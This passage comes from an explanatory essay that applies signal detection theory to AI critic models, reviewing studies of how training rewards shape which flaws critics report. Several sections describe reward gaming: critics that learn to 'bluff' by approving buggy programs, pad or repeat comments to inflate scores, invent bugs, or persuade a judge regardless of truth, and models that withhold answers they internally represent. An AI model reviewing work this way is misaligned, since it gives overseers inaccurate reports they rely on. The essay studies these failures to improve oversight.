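The criterion isn't itself the price of a false alarm, but we can calculate one from the other. With two bell curves of equal spread, evidence exactly at the cut-off multiplies the odds of a flaw by e^(c × d'). The reporting threshold q* therefore satisfies

q*/(1 − q*) = (odds before reading the program) × e^(c × d').

If half of all programs are flawed, the odds that a program is flawed are 1 before the critic reads it. For B, e^(0.59 × 1.68) is 2.7, so q* is 0.73. B therefore behaves as though a false alarm loses 2.7 times as much as catching a flaw gains. For A and C, q* is 0.5.

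The formula also shows that critics with the same weights for hits and errors can have very different criteria. With the weights for the 10-minute bug, q* is 4/13. If half of the programs are flawed, the best c for a critic as sensitive as A is −0.48, which gives 91% hits and 36% false alarms. For a critic as insensitive as C, the best c is −1.60, which gives 97% hits and 91% false alarms. The less sensitive critic's evidence barely changes the odds that a program is flawed, so it does best to report a flaw in almost every program. Indiscriminate reporting can therefore come from poor sensitivity, even in a critic that gives false alarms their proper weight.

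Another example uses the invented record of a hundred programs, on the assumption that each program has at most one real flaw and at most one false alarm of each kind, and that the critic has an accurate idea of how common each kind is.

| | Wrong results | Security holes |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 24 of 28, or 86% | 6 of 12, or 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 3 of 72, or 4.2% | 5 of 88, or 5.7% |
| d' | 2.80 | 1.58 |
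| c | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Threshold q* | 0.50 | 0.32 |

This critic reports possible security holes at a lower probability than possible wrong results, so it accepts more false alarms to catch one. It still misses more of them because they are rarer and it is worse at recognising them. Judging by c alone, the critic would seem more reluctant to report security holes, but c does not allow for their rarity, which means it takes more evidence to make one probable.

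These values also depend on what we count as an opportunity for a false alarm. If we counted one verdict per line instead of one per program, there would be far more sound cases, and both d' and c would be higher. We can compare critics only if we count their verdicts the same way.

### Reviewers with the same errors and different abilities

Published error rates for real models show similar contrasts. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. They asked five models from 2024 and 2025 to judge, without running the code, whether each solution met its requirement. The results below are for QuixBugs, a set of 40 short algorithmic programs, when the models answered only yes or no. The last two columns follow from the published rates.

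| Model | Buggy programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.5% | 52.5% | 0.54 | −0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | −0.70 |

Mistral's record is the same as C's. Llama caught more bugs than Mistral, but its sensitivity (d') was almost identical, so it seems to have caught them by rejecting more programs overall. Claude rejected as many correct programs as Mistral but caught far more bugs, which shows greater ability to detect them. These estimates are rough because there were only 40 programs of each type. The 95% confidence interval for Mistral's d' runs from about 0 to 1.1.

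In this yes-or-no format, none of the five models had a positive criterion on any of the three benchmarks, meaning that they wrongly rejected correct programs at least as often as they accepted buggy ones. Reluctance to report bugs is therefore a poor explanation for the ones they missed. When Jin and Chen asked for reasons, 48% of the explanations for false rejections alleged an error in the program's logic, and complaints about style or speed were rare, so the false alarms were mostly hallucinated flaws rather than nitpicks.

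### Changing readiness without changing ability

A critic that misses more bugs after training may still be able to recognise them as well as before, if training can change its criterion without changing its sensitivity. The best evidence that training can do this comes from decisions about whether to act. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built FlipAct, a test in which a model decides whether using a tool is wise in a given situation. These yes-or-no decisions have the same structure as a critic's decision to report a flaw, though FlipAct doesn't test critique itself.

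An ordinary benchmark labels each case only as "act" or "don't act", so the criterion it yields depends on its particular mixture of easy and hard cases. FlipAct instead calculates the strength of the evidence in each question. It represents the state of the world as a whole number v, with 0 as the goal, and a tool as a change of one to three steps in either direction. The evidence for using the tool is

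ΔU = |v| − |v + change|,

or how much closer to the goal the tool brings things. A very dry room has v = −2. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings it to 0, so ΔU = 2 and the right answer is yes. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps brings it to −5, so ΔU = −3 and the right answer is no. In a dangerously wet room the answers are reversed, although the model needs the same knowledge of the two machines.

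Dong and colleagues put 1,880 such questions to 44 open models and fitted a curve to how often each model answered yes at each value of ΔU. The steepness of the curve measures sensitivity, and the criterion is the value of ΔU at which the curve crosses 50%. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family. In Qwen3, for example, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. Sensitivity on these questions also agreed with sensitivity on three of four other benchmarks about when to act.

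The criterion was biased against using the tool in 18 of the 21 models for which the researchers could determine it well. Model size did not explain the direction of the bias. Two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral-Small had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, on opposite sides of the correct boundary. Part of the apparent effect was a bias toward the word "No". When the researchers reversed the question, so that "No" meant using the tool, four of the 16 models tested had nearly neutral criteria, and the other 12 were still biased against using it.

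The researchers then tried to change only the criterion. Adding a certain pattern to a model's internal activations, which is called steering, made the model more likely to act. They used distillation to put this change into the weights of four models, training an unsteered copy of each to reproduce the steered version's answers. The results on questions outside the training half were as follows.

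| Model | Sensitivity before and after | Criterion before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, 0.55 | +2.33, −2.11 | 60%, 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, 0.73 | +1.88, +0.86 | 65%, 70% |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36, 0.35 | +2.17, +0.30 | 59%, 61% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59, 0.42 | +3.47, +0.19 | 59%, 62% |

None of the changes in sensitivity was statistically significant, although the tests could not exclude a meaningful change in Qwen3-8B or Mistral-24B. Accuracy rose because all four models had been too reluctant to act. On other benchmarks, where some of them were already too ready to act, the same change usually lowered accuracy. In contrast, training on the correct answers raised sensitivity in all four models and accuracy by 17 to 24 points, but also moved the criterion.

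Most of the distilled change on FlipAct was a stronger preference for answering "Yes", which has no direct equivalent in a critic that writes comments. But the models also became somewhat readier to act on two benchmarks with no yes-or-no answers. Dong and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that reinforcement learning with binary preferences or rewards shifts a model's readiness to act in a similar way. If so, it would matter a great deal for critics, since developers often train them with such rewards.

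A model's criterion on FlipAct poorly predicted its criterion on the four other benchmarks, with correlations close to zero on three of them. An observer should therefore measure a critic's criterion on the kind of work it reviews rather than on another task.

Sensitivity and the criterion can also change together. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran 168,000 trials with three models and varied the temperature, which controls how random their output is. Raising the temperature shifted the criterion and increased sensitivity.

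Sometimes d' changes only because the two bell curves have unequal spreads. On one benchmark, the distilled Qwen3-8B's criterion moved by almost two standard deviations and its d' rose by 0.72, which would suggest a large gain in ability, but its AUC, which doesn't depend on the criterion, fell by 0.01. An observer who has only one pair of rates for a critic can't detect this problem, but one who has a confidence score for each verdict can check by calculating the AUC.

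### Overseers that read an account of the work

A critic may review an answer together with the generator's account of how it reached that answer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether such accounts, which they call procedural traces, make a reviewing model gullible or suspicious. Five overseers each judged restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as a low price and good service. In each of 19 tasks, the recommendation either met every requirement or broke exactly one, and the overseers could always see a customer review that revealed the violation. The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same and varied the trace, from none to eight steps that included a claim to have verified the requirement in question.

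Across 4,551 judgements, longer traces made the overseers reject more correct recommendations but did not make them miss errors. The figures below pool all five overseers' judgements from cases where the reviews did not name the restaurant they described.

| Trace | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
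| Detailed, with a claim of verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the traces changed the criterion but not sensitivity. The rise in false alarms is clear, but the claim about sensitivity is less secure because the errors were too easy to find. With a hit rate of 100%, z(H) is infinite, so researchers use a standard correction that adds half a hit to the count, and the estimate of d' then depends heavily on it. A single missed error among the roughly 285 judgements behind the third row would have lowered its d' from about 2.7 to 2.3.

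The results for individual models raise the same doubt. As the trace grew, Qwen3-Next-80B's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while its hit rate stayed at or near 100%. Its calculated d' fell from about 2.2 without a trace to 0.7 with the longest one. This drop could be a real loss of discrimination, or it could have occurred only because the hit rate had no room to rise. Telling which would require a test with subtler errors.

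Labelling each review with the name of its restaurant cut the odds of a false rejection by about two thirds. The labels gave the overseers information they had lacked, which probably improved their sensitivity as well as making them less suspicious. Even with labels, longer traces still led to more false alarms in three of the five models. The traces had little effect on the other two, both versions of Claude Opus, in either condition. A critic's criterion may therefore depend on what accompanies the work, as well as on the critic's instructions and training.

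### Knowledge that a critic does not put into words

A critic might also detect that something is wrong but be unable to name the flaw. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). In their main task, a model summarised one aspect of a passage. In one example, it had to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king, and it described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the story takes place in a video game.

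The researchers used examples from human contractors to train each model to write summaries, judge whether a summary had any flaw, and write a critique of it. They trained each model on all three tasks together so that any information it used to judge a summary would also be available when it wrote a critique.

The model's critiques were informative. One group of contractors wrote summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, and a second group looked for it. The second group found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they could see eight of the model's critiques. The share of their own critiques that were valid hardly changed (73% without help, 71% with it).

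To compare the three abilities on one scale, Saunders and colleagues measured how much each could improve the model's answers:

- For generating, they took the average quality of a single answer.
- For discriminating, they sampled two answers and kept the one that the model considered less likely to have a flaw.
- For critiquing, they sampled two answers, had the model criticise both, and kept the one whose critique a person found less serious or invalid.

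If a model selects better answers by discriminating than by critiquing, it seems to have information about flaws that its critiques don't convey. The researchers found such a gap for the summaries, and it stayed about the same size as the models grew. They also found a gap for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a critique must name a condition that the answer fails to satisfy. But critiquing did better than discriminating on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions.

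The researchers made the model write a critique of every answer, even a perfect one, so the gap for summaries can't come from the model staying silent, which would be the simplest form of reluctance. The gap must come from something else, such as difficulty in putting a flaw into words or the limits of a single attempt. Using critiques to choose between answers led to better choices when a person could look at eight critiques of each answer instead of one, which suggests that one critique did not cover everything the model could say.

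The measure has biases in both directions. It favours critiquing because a person checks each critique, so the model can offer complaints it has little confidence in and let the person discard the false ones. But a discriminator can do well without detecting any flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise the writing style of a contractor whose summaries are often poor, which would give it good reason to expect a flaw even though it had none to report.

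A discriminator can also fail to show which flaws a model is able to find. McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to predict whether a contractor had planted a bug in a program. They used a large amount of extra code chosen to maximise the discriminators' accuracy. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to extract a model's knowledge.

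The result is good evidence that the discriminator lacked information that the critics had, because the critics had to identify a specific bug, which is much harder to do by luck than giving the right verdict on a whole program. An observer who used the discriminator to decide which misses were due to inability would wrongly count many flaws that a critic can find as ones it cannot. A hit rate of 54% is still hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, as critic C shows, and a critique with several comments has several chances to mention the bug.

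Later researchers have looked for unexpressed knowledge using a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. *Inside-Out* (2025) tested how well three models recognise correct answers to factual questions. In all 12 combinations of model and type of fact, scores based on internal activations revealed more knowledge than any measure based on the model's output. The average difference was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. A probe can even find a representation of the truth in a model that has learned to bluff.

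*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that much of this supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output. It uses the margin between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" rather than the model's verdict. In its tests, this margin separated valid from invalid items with a score between 0.887 and 0.980, where 0.5 is chance. A probe added 0.076 to that score for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The verdicts were unreliable because the models set their cut-off in the wrong place, and correcting the cut-off fixed most of the problem. On a spatial-reasoning problem that a model could not solve, the same method correctly found no hidden knowledge.

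In signal detection terms, the models in those tests had good sensitivity and a badly placed criterion, like a more extreme version of B. The same measurement would help explain why the critic missed the bug on line 7 of the sensor function. An observer could collect many pairs of programs that are identical except that one discards genuine zeros, and compare the critic's margins for "flawed". If the margin is usually higher for the buggy program but the verdict is "sound" for both, the critic can detect the bug and its cut-off is too high. If the margins are no different, the critic probably can't detect the bug, and its failure to report it is no evidence about its objective.

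## How checkable rewards shape what a critic reports

If a critic can detect a flaw but doesn't report it, something in its training probably discouraged the report. To find out which rewards have this effect, researchers have to train a critic on a chosen reward and count the errors. The clearest experiments use work that a program can check, such as school mathematics or short Python functions, because raters' mistakes then can't affect the results.

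### Rewarding the revised answer

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained critics on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A generator answers a problem, the critic gives a verdict and comments, and the generator answers again. Both models were versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The researchers first trained the generator to follow critiques faithfully and then froze it, so that only the critic could change. They compared three rewards:

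- The refinement reward is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- The improvement reward is 1 when a wrong answer becomes right, −1 when a right answer becomes wrong, and 0 otherwise.
- The correction reward is 1 when a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 when a right answer stays right, and 0 whenever the second answer is wrong.

With the refinement and improvement rewards, the critic became too conservative. The generator changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but did not get much better at fixing wrong answers. With the correction reward, the critic became too aggressive, so the generator fixed more wrong answers but kept changing right answers to wrong ones. Each reward improved the critic's verdicts on either right answers or wrong ones and worsened its verdicts on the other kind.

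It makes sense that the refinement and improvement rewards had the same effect. They differ only by the score of the first answer, which the critic can't influence, so for any given answer they rank all possible critiques in the same order.

The correction reward penalises false alarms less than the refinement reward does. Suppose the critic assigns probability p to an answer being wrong, and that a complaint is as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Under the refinement reward, spoiling an answer loses as much as fixing one gains, so the critic should complain when p is above 1/2. Under the correction reward, spoiling an answer loses only 0.2 while fixing one gains 1, so the threshold falls to 0.2/1.2, or 1/6. Without a critic, the generator got 66% of problems right, so a typical answer was 34% likely to be wrong, which is between the two thresholds. A critic that could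 barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones would therefore approve nearly everything under the refinement reward and object to nearly everything under the correction reward.

Xi and colleagues explain the failures more generally. All three rewards depend on the generator's second answer, so they train the critic to be helpful but do not check whether its verdicts are right. Their remedy trains the critic in two stages of 500 steps each. In the first, the critic earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. In the second, it earns the refinement reward plus 0.2 for a right verdict, and a penalty keeps it from drifting far from the first-stage critic. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

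| Critic's training | Generator's accuracy after revising | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Reinforcement on the revised answer only | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| Both stages, with the correction reward in the second | 47.7% | 82.0% |
| Both stages, with no reward for verdicts or drift penalty in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% |

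Most of the improvement was in the verdicts. The refinement and correction rewards had produced opposite errors on GSM8K, but here they produced almost the same results once the developers also rewarded the critic for correct verdicts. So an observer who sees balanced errors can't easily tell which of the two rewards the developers used.

### Right verdicts and useful comments

A critic can give accurate verdicts without making useful comments. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B to imitate about 10,000 critiques from a stronger model, all with correct verdicts. On problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, the share of correct verdicts rose from 52% to 81%. But the generator solved only 15.0% of the problems after reading the critiques, compared with 14.4% without them. The critic often reached the correct verdict through flawed or superficial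 reasoning, and its advice was too vague to act on.

Tang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with the reward

(1 if the verdict is right) + λ × (share of eight revised answers that are right).

The second term counts only if the critic correctly identified the first answer as wrong. They varied whether and when they included this term. The figures below are the generator's accuracy after one round of critique.

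| Training after imitation | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Verdict reward, trained for longer | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Both terms from the start | 19.5% | 21.4% | 54.3% |
| Verdict reward, then both terms | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

Longer training on verdicts alone accounts for about three quarters of the total gain, so reinforcing correct verdicts made the comments more useful, although imitating them had not. Rewarding successful revisions added one to two points. With a stronger base model, this reward added about one point on AIME 2025 and nothing on the other two sets.

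The extra term also slightly biases the critic towards complaints. With λ = 1, if a fifth of the revisions succeed, the critic earns 1.2 for catching a wrong answer and 1 for approving a right one. This lowers the probability of error at which it should call an answer wrong from 50% to 1/2.2, or about 45%.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, made a similar comparison for web pages. A single model, Qwen3.5-9B, writes a page, criticises it and revises it. Software tests the page in a real browser, but the critic sees only the requirements and the source code. It predicts which requirements the page fails, and its diagnosis score is

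D = (accuracy on failed requirements) + (accuracy on satisfied requirements) − 1.

In signal detection terms, this reward, D, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. A critic that condemns everything or approves everything scores 0. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal spread, D is highest at the neutral criterion, c = 0, even when flaws are rare.

The helpfulness score, H, is the average test score of three revised pages minus the original page's score. The researchers compared four ways of using the two scores. The table shows performance on two benchmarks before and after one round of critique and revision.

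| Critic's reward | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| D only | 36.9, 40.5 | 26.6%, 33.2% |
| H only | 34.3, 38.0 | 22.7%, 34.6% |
| H + 0.2D from the start | 37.3, 39.5 | 29.1%, 33.2% |
| D at first, then H + 0.2D | 39.1, 41.5 | 34.2%, 38.9% |

Meng and colleagues conclude that a critic should learn to diagnose before it learns to help. The staged reward produced the best pages, but most of its advantage was already present in the first drafts. Revision added 2.4 points on WebRise and 4.7 on WebGen-Bench, compared with 3.7 and 11.9 when the critic's reward was H alone. These smaller gains don't mean the critiques were worse, since better drafts leave less to fix. But because one model plays every role, the comparison is weak evidence about how the reward changed the critiques.

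Rewarding only the verdict is especially risky when there are two possible verdicts, because a random choice is right half the time, whatever the critique contains. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied critics that compare two responses, criticise both and choose the better one. Even strong models often chose correctly but gave critiques that were wrong or limited to nitpicks. The rate was 26% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a specialised model with 7 billion parameters. In mathematics, where a lucky guess is much less likely, a right answer rarely came with invalid reasoning.

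### Paying for proof of a bug

In *Honesty Is a Race*, the critic receives a reward of *r* for proving a program wrong with a working counterexample, and a fixed reward of *b* for answering CORRECT, which is not checked. The critic therefore always receives *b* for answering CORRECT, even when the program is buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov, who designed the reward, call a CORRECT answer on a buggy program a bluff.

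To see when training favours the bluff, suppose the critic's counterexamples work on a share p of buggy programs. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of n answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If k of the answers are bluffs and the rest are attempts at a counterexample, the average reward in the group is expected to be

(kb + (n − k)pr) / n.

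Subtracting this from b gives the expected advantage of a bluff, and subtracting it from pr gives that of an attempt:

- bluff: (b − pr)(n − k)/n
- attempt: (pr − b)k/n.

Whatever the mixture of answers, training makes attempts more common if pr is greater than b, and bluffs more common if it is smaller. So the critic should keep reporting bugs only if

pr/b > 1.

For example, if p = 0.7, b = 0.3 and r = 0.4, an attempt earns 0.28 on average and the ratio is 0.93, so bluffing earns more. If r is 0.5 instead, an attempt earns 0.35 and the ratio is 1.17, so reporting earns more. When r = 0.4, the bluffs in a group of eight with four bluffs have an expected advantage of only 0.01. But thousands of small updates in the same direction can turn a critic that could prove 70% of bugs into one that reports none.

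The same condition follows from the reporting threshold. If the critic thinks a program is flawed with probability q, a bug report earns qpr on average and CORRECT earns b. The critic should report when q is above b/(pr), so

q* = b/(pr).

When pr/b is below 1, the threshold q* is above 1, and the critic should not report a bug even at 100% confidence. q* is 1.07 when r = 0.4 and 0.86 when r = 0.5. This assumes that p is the same for every bug.

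Bottman and Oblomkov tested two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, on Python functions. Half the functions were correct, and each of the others had one change that made it fail a test. In the table below, the ratio uses each model's p before reinforcement learning (0.735 and 0.708). The values of d' and the last column follow from the published rates and signal detection formulas.

| Model | pr/b | Bugs reported | Correct programs approved | d' | q* set by the reward | q* inferred from errors |
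|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 66% | 80% | 1.25 | – | – |
| Qwen | 0.95 | 0% | 100% | – | 1.05 | – |
| Qwen | 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen | 2 | 74% | 79% | 1.45 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Qwen | 3 | 93% | 45% | 1.35 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Phi | Before training | 65% | 74% | 1.03 | – | – |
| Phi | 0.95 | 3% | 100% | – | 1.05 | – |
| Phi | 1.25 | 49% | 94% | 1.53 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
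| Phi | 2 | 66% | 78% | 1.18 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Phi | 3 | 87% | 52% | 1.18 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The reward mostly changed how readily the models reported bugs. As the ratio rose from 1.25 to 3, Qwen's criterion fell from 1.08 to −0.80, while its sensitivity hardly changed. Dong and colleagues conjectured this kind of effect for reinforcement learning but did not test it.

The last two columns match surprisingly well. Someone who knew only the errors, the share of buggy programs and how often the counterexamples worked could have estimated the payoffs fairly accurately. Part of the match may be luck. The counterexamples improved during training, and using their final success rate raises the largest gap from 0.08 to 0.12. At a ratio of 1.25, both models were still changing when training ended, and each row comes from only one run.

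Raising the reward for reporting bugs can make a critic reject more correct programs. At a ratio of 3, Qwen approved only 45% of correct programs and Phi only 52%, even though they got no reward for calling a correct program buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov explain this as a spillover, in which updates that make BUGGY more likely on buggy programs also make it more likely on correct ones. They had estimated from the models' gradients that the spillover would dominate above a ratio of about 2.2. The threshold rule also predicts many false alarms. At a ratio of 3, a critic maximises its expected reward by reporting any program that is at least one-third likely to be buggy, so one that can't reliably tell buggy programs from correct ones should report many correct programs as buggy.

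The threshold rule is less accurate when reporting a bug has only a slightly higher expected reward than answering CORRECT. At a ratio of 0.95, Qwen would still have earned more by reporting a bug on any program where its counterexamples worked more than 77% of the time. There must have been some such programs, but Qwen reported no bugs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model behaved similarly on maths problems, where it could answer or say "I don't know". It lost about 9.4 points for a wrong answer and gained 1 for a right one, so it should have answered whenever it was at least 90% likely to be right. After training, it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had previously solved in eight attempts out of eight. An observer who assumed the model abstained only when that maximised its expected reward would greatly overestimate the penalty.

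### Why the same reward gives different errors over time

A critic's errors also depend on how long it has been training. At a ratio of 1.25, reporting a bug earns more reward than bluffing, but the share of bugs that Qwen reported fell from 66% to 26% after ten training steps and to 0% after thirty, before recovering to 39% by step 100. Testing the critic at step 30 would have given the same result as in the run at 0.95, where the reward favoured bluffing.

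This early dip comes from the correct programs. CORRECT is the right answer on them, and at first the model doesn't separate the two groups well, so an update that encourages CORRECT on a sound program also encourages it on a buggy one. Bottman and Oblomkov include this pull in a stricter condition for the share of reported bugs to rise at a given step:

pr/b > 1 + κ.

On code, κ = s × W(correct)/W(buggy). Each program adds h(1 − h) to the W of its group, where h is the probability that the model calls it buggy, and s measures how strongly updates on correct programs carry over to buggy ones. A program whose verdict is a toss-up adds 1/4, and one that always gets the same verdict adds nothing, because a group of identical verdicts gives the algorithm nothing to choose between. (Strictly, p in this condition is an average that gives more weight to the programs the model is undecided about.)

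For both code models, 1 + κ began at about 2.1. A ratio of 1.25 is below that, so reports became rarer at first. Once the model consistently approved the correct programs, those programs stopped adding to κ, the required ratio fell back towards 1, and reports recovered. In one run, the researchers removed the correct programs from training. The initial drop in reports disappeared and Qwen reported 92% of bugs by step 10, but by step 30 it was calling every correct program buggy.

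The success rate p also changes. Only counterexamples that work are rewarded, so the critic gets better at producing them, and a ratio that starts just below 1 can rise above it. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this in a logic task for which they could generate unlimited problems. A 3-billion-parameter model reads facts and rules and decides whether they imply a given conclusion. It receives *b* for answering that they do without a valid proof. It receives *r* for answering that they don't, provided it also correctly lists everything that does follow.

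Before this training, the model's lists were correct 77% of the time. At a ratio of 0.95, its share of correct "doesn't follow" verdicts fell sharply in all four runs, in one case to 6%. But the lists it still produced became more accurate, with a success rate of 86–87%. This raised the ratio to about 1.06, and by step 160 the share of correct verdicts had recovered to between 68% and 85%. At a ratio of 0.80, the model stopped giving lists before they could improve enough, and it never recovered.

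To confirm that improvement was the cause, the researchers replaced the check with a lottery that gave a reward of *r* to 77% of the lists at random, correct or not. The average reward was the same at the start, but improving the lists no longer increased it. All four lottery runs at 0.95 ended with at most 1% of correct "doesn't follow" verdicts. So two rewards with the same starting average can produce critics that behave in opposite ways.

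The models that stopped saying a conclusion didn't follow still represented the right answer internally. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe on the model's activations to tell whether the conclusion followed. When they applied the unchanged probe to ten models that had collapsed into claiming that it always did, its AUC was still between 0.92 and 0.99. At its original cut-off, though, the probe classified the conclusion as following in 55–98% of the problems where it didn't. The two groups of problems had shifted along the probe's scale but remained well separated, as if the criterion had changed but not the sensitivity. Because the models could still tell the cases apart, their misses are good evidence about what training rewarded. The researchers did not run this test on the code models.

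### Errors that the reward does not count

Critics that write free-form comments can err in more ways than critics that give only a verdict, and training tends to increase whichever errors the reward doesn't penalise. Wang and colleagues wanted to reward good critiques as well as right choices, so they had another model compare each critique with one written by a person. At first, they measured recall, the share of the person's points that the critic also made. The critic learned to write too many comments, and its reward rose while its performance on benchmarks fell.

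They then used the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). If a person made four points and the critic makes forty comments that include all four, recall is 100% but precision is 10%, and F1 is only 0.18. This removes the incentive to flood the reader with different complaints.

In long training runs with F1, the critic began to repeat the same critique. Wang and colleagues give the critic a bonus when F1 is above 0.5, and repetition could earn it, depending on how the comparing model counts repeats. Suppose two of a critic's six comments match two of the person's four points. Precision is 33%, recall is 50%, and F1 is 0.4, so the critic gets no bonus. If it makes each matching comment five times and every repeat counts, ten of its fourteen comments match. Precision rises to 71% and F1 to 0.59, so the critic gets the bonus without having found anything new. The researchers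 responded by telling the comparing model to check for repeated arguments first.

Similar padding can occur in code review. In *Sphinx*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to review pull requests. Its reward was the share of items on a checklist of code problems that its review covered. A longer review has more chances to cover an item, so they multiplied the reward by a length penalty. This penalty factor stays at 1 up to a set multiple of a reference length. Beyond a higher multiple, it falls with the square of the excess, to a fixed minimum.

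When Zhang and colleagues removed the length penalty, the model's checklist coverage score barely changed, from 25.7 to 25.4, but its BLEU score, which measures word sequences shared with the reference reviews, fell from 11.5 to 3.3. They attribute this to very wordy reviews that superficially matched the checklist. Judged on coverage alone, the two critics would have seemed equally good. The penalty is crude, because it lowers the reward for a long, accurate review but not for a short, false one.

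A test suite can leave a similar gap. *PreciseCoder* (2026) studies models that repair code rather than comment on it, but every unnecessary repair implies a hallucinated flaw. When the reward depended only on whether the final program passed its tests, it did not penalise needless changes that broke nothing, and the models learned to invent bugs in correct code. Rewarding the precision and recall of the changes made repairs more accurate, while about the same share of programs passed. The models also did less damage to software that someone had already fixed.

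Checkable rewards don't always lead to these problems. In *ExecuCritic* (2026), a critic helped train a code generator, and the researchers tied the critic to the results of running the code. They saw no reward gaming and suggest that this tie prevented it, though they did not test critics that set out to exploit the reward. Their method also needs an automated test for every training problem, which rules out tasks such as reviewing documentation.

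### From rewards to errors, and back

Together, the experiments suggest which errors to expect from each reward.

| What the reward pays for | Errors to expect |
|---|---|
| A right answer after revision | Missed flaws when most work is sound |
| Mainly turning wrong answers into right ones | False alarms that spoil sound work |
| A right verdict, whatever the explanation | Right verdicts with wrong, vague or trivial comments |
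| Equal accuracy on flawed and sound work | A balance of misses and false alarms |
| Unchecked approval, more than an attempt to prove a bug | Nearly all flaws missed and almost no false alarms |
| A proven bug, far more than approval | Few misses, but much sound work rejected |
| Recall of known flaws | Floods of comments |
| Precision and recall, with repeats counted | The same comment many times |
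| Checklist coverage, with no limit on length | Padded reviews |
| Passing tests, however many changes it takes | Invented bugs in sound code |

The fourth row follows from the formula for D, and the other rows come from experiments, mostly with small models. All the rows concern rewards based on an external check or reference. Critics rewarded for convincing a judge may err differently.

The table gives the likely errors for a known reward. To infer the reward from the errors, an observer would also need to rule out every other possible cause of those errors, including chance. In the logic task at a ratio of 0.93, two runs differed only in the order of the training problems. At step 100, one gave the right verdict on 76% of problems where the conclusion didn't follow, and the other on 35%.

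A model's errors can also depend on the rewards it received earlier in training. On a harder version of the task, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model from the start with rewards that gave a ratio of 0.92. Over three runs, its share of correct "doesn't follow" verdicts fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%. They gave another copy the same final rewards, but only after a period in which it received no reward for claims without valid proof. That copy's share never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the two models' different errors that their final rewards differed.

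## What critics learn when they must convince a judge

No program can check whether an essay misleads its readers or a research plan overlooks a simpler explanation, so developers need a judge to train critics for such work. The judge may be a person, as in CriticGPT's training, or another language model. The critic's reward depends on the judge's opinion, so the critic can increase its reward by persuading the judge that a flaw is real, whether or not it is.

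### Persuading and informing

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a training method in which two models argue before a judge and each receives a higher reward for winning. In one version, a generator answers a question, a critic responds, and the judge votes several times on whether the answer is correct. The generator receives r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r. If six of eight votes go to the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. This rewards persuasion, because neither model's reward depends on whether the answer is right. To reward the critic for informing the judge, training would instead give it the share of votes that match the truth.

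The two rewards lead to very different reporting thresholds. Suppose an objection lowers the generator's share of votes by w if the answer is wrong and by v if it is right. If the critic thinks the answer is wrong with probability p, objecting instead of approving changes its expected reward by

- informing: pw − (1 − p)v
- persuading: pw + (1 − p)v.

Under the informing reward, the critic should object when p is above v/(v + w), which is 0.2 when w = 0.4 and v = 0.1. Under the persuading reward, objecting raises the expected reward at every p, so the threshold is 0 and the critic should object to everything, including answers it is sure are right.

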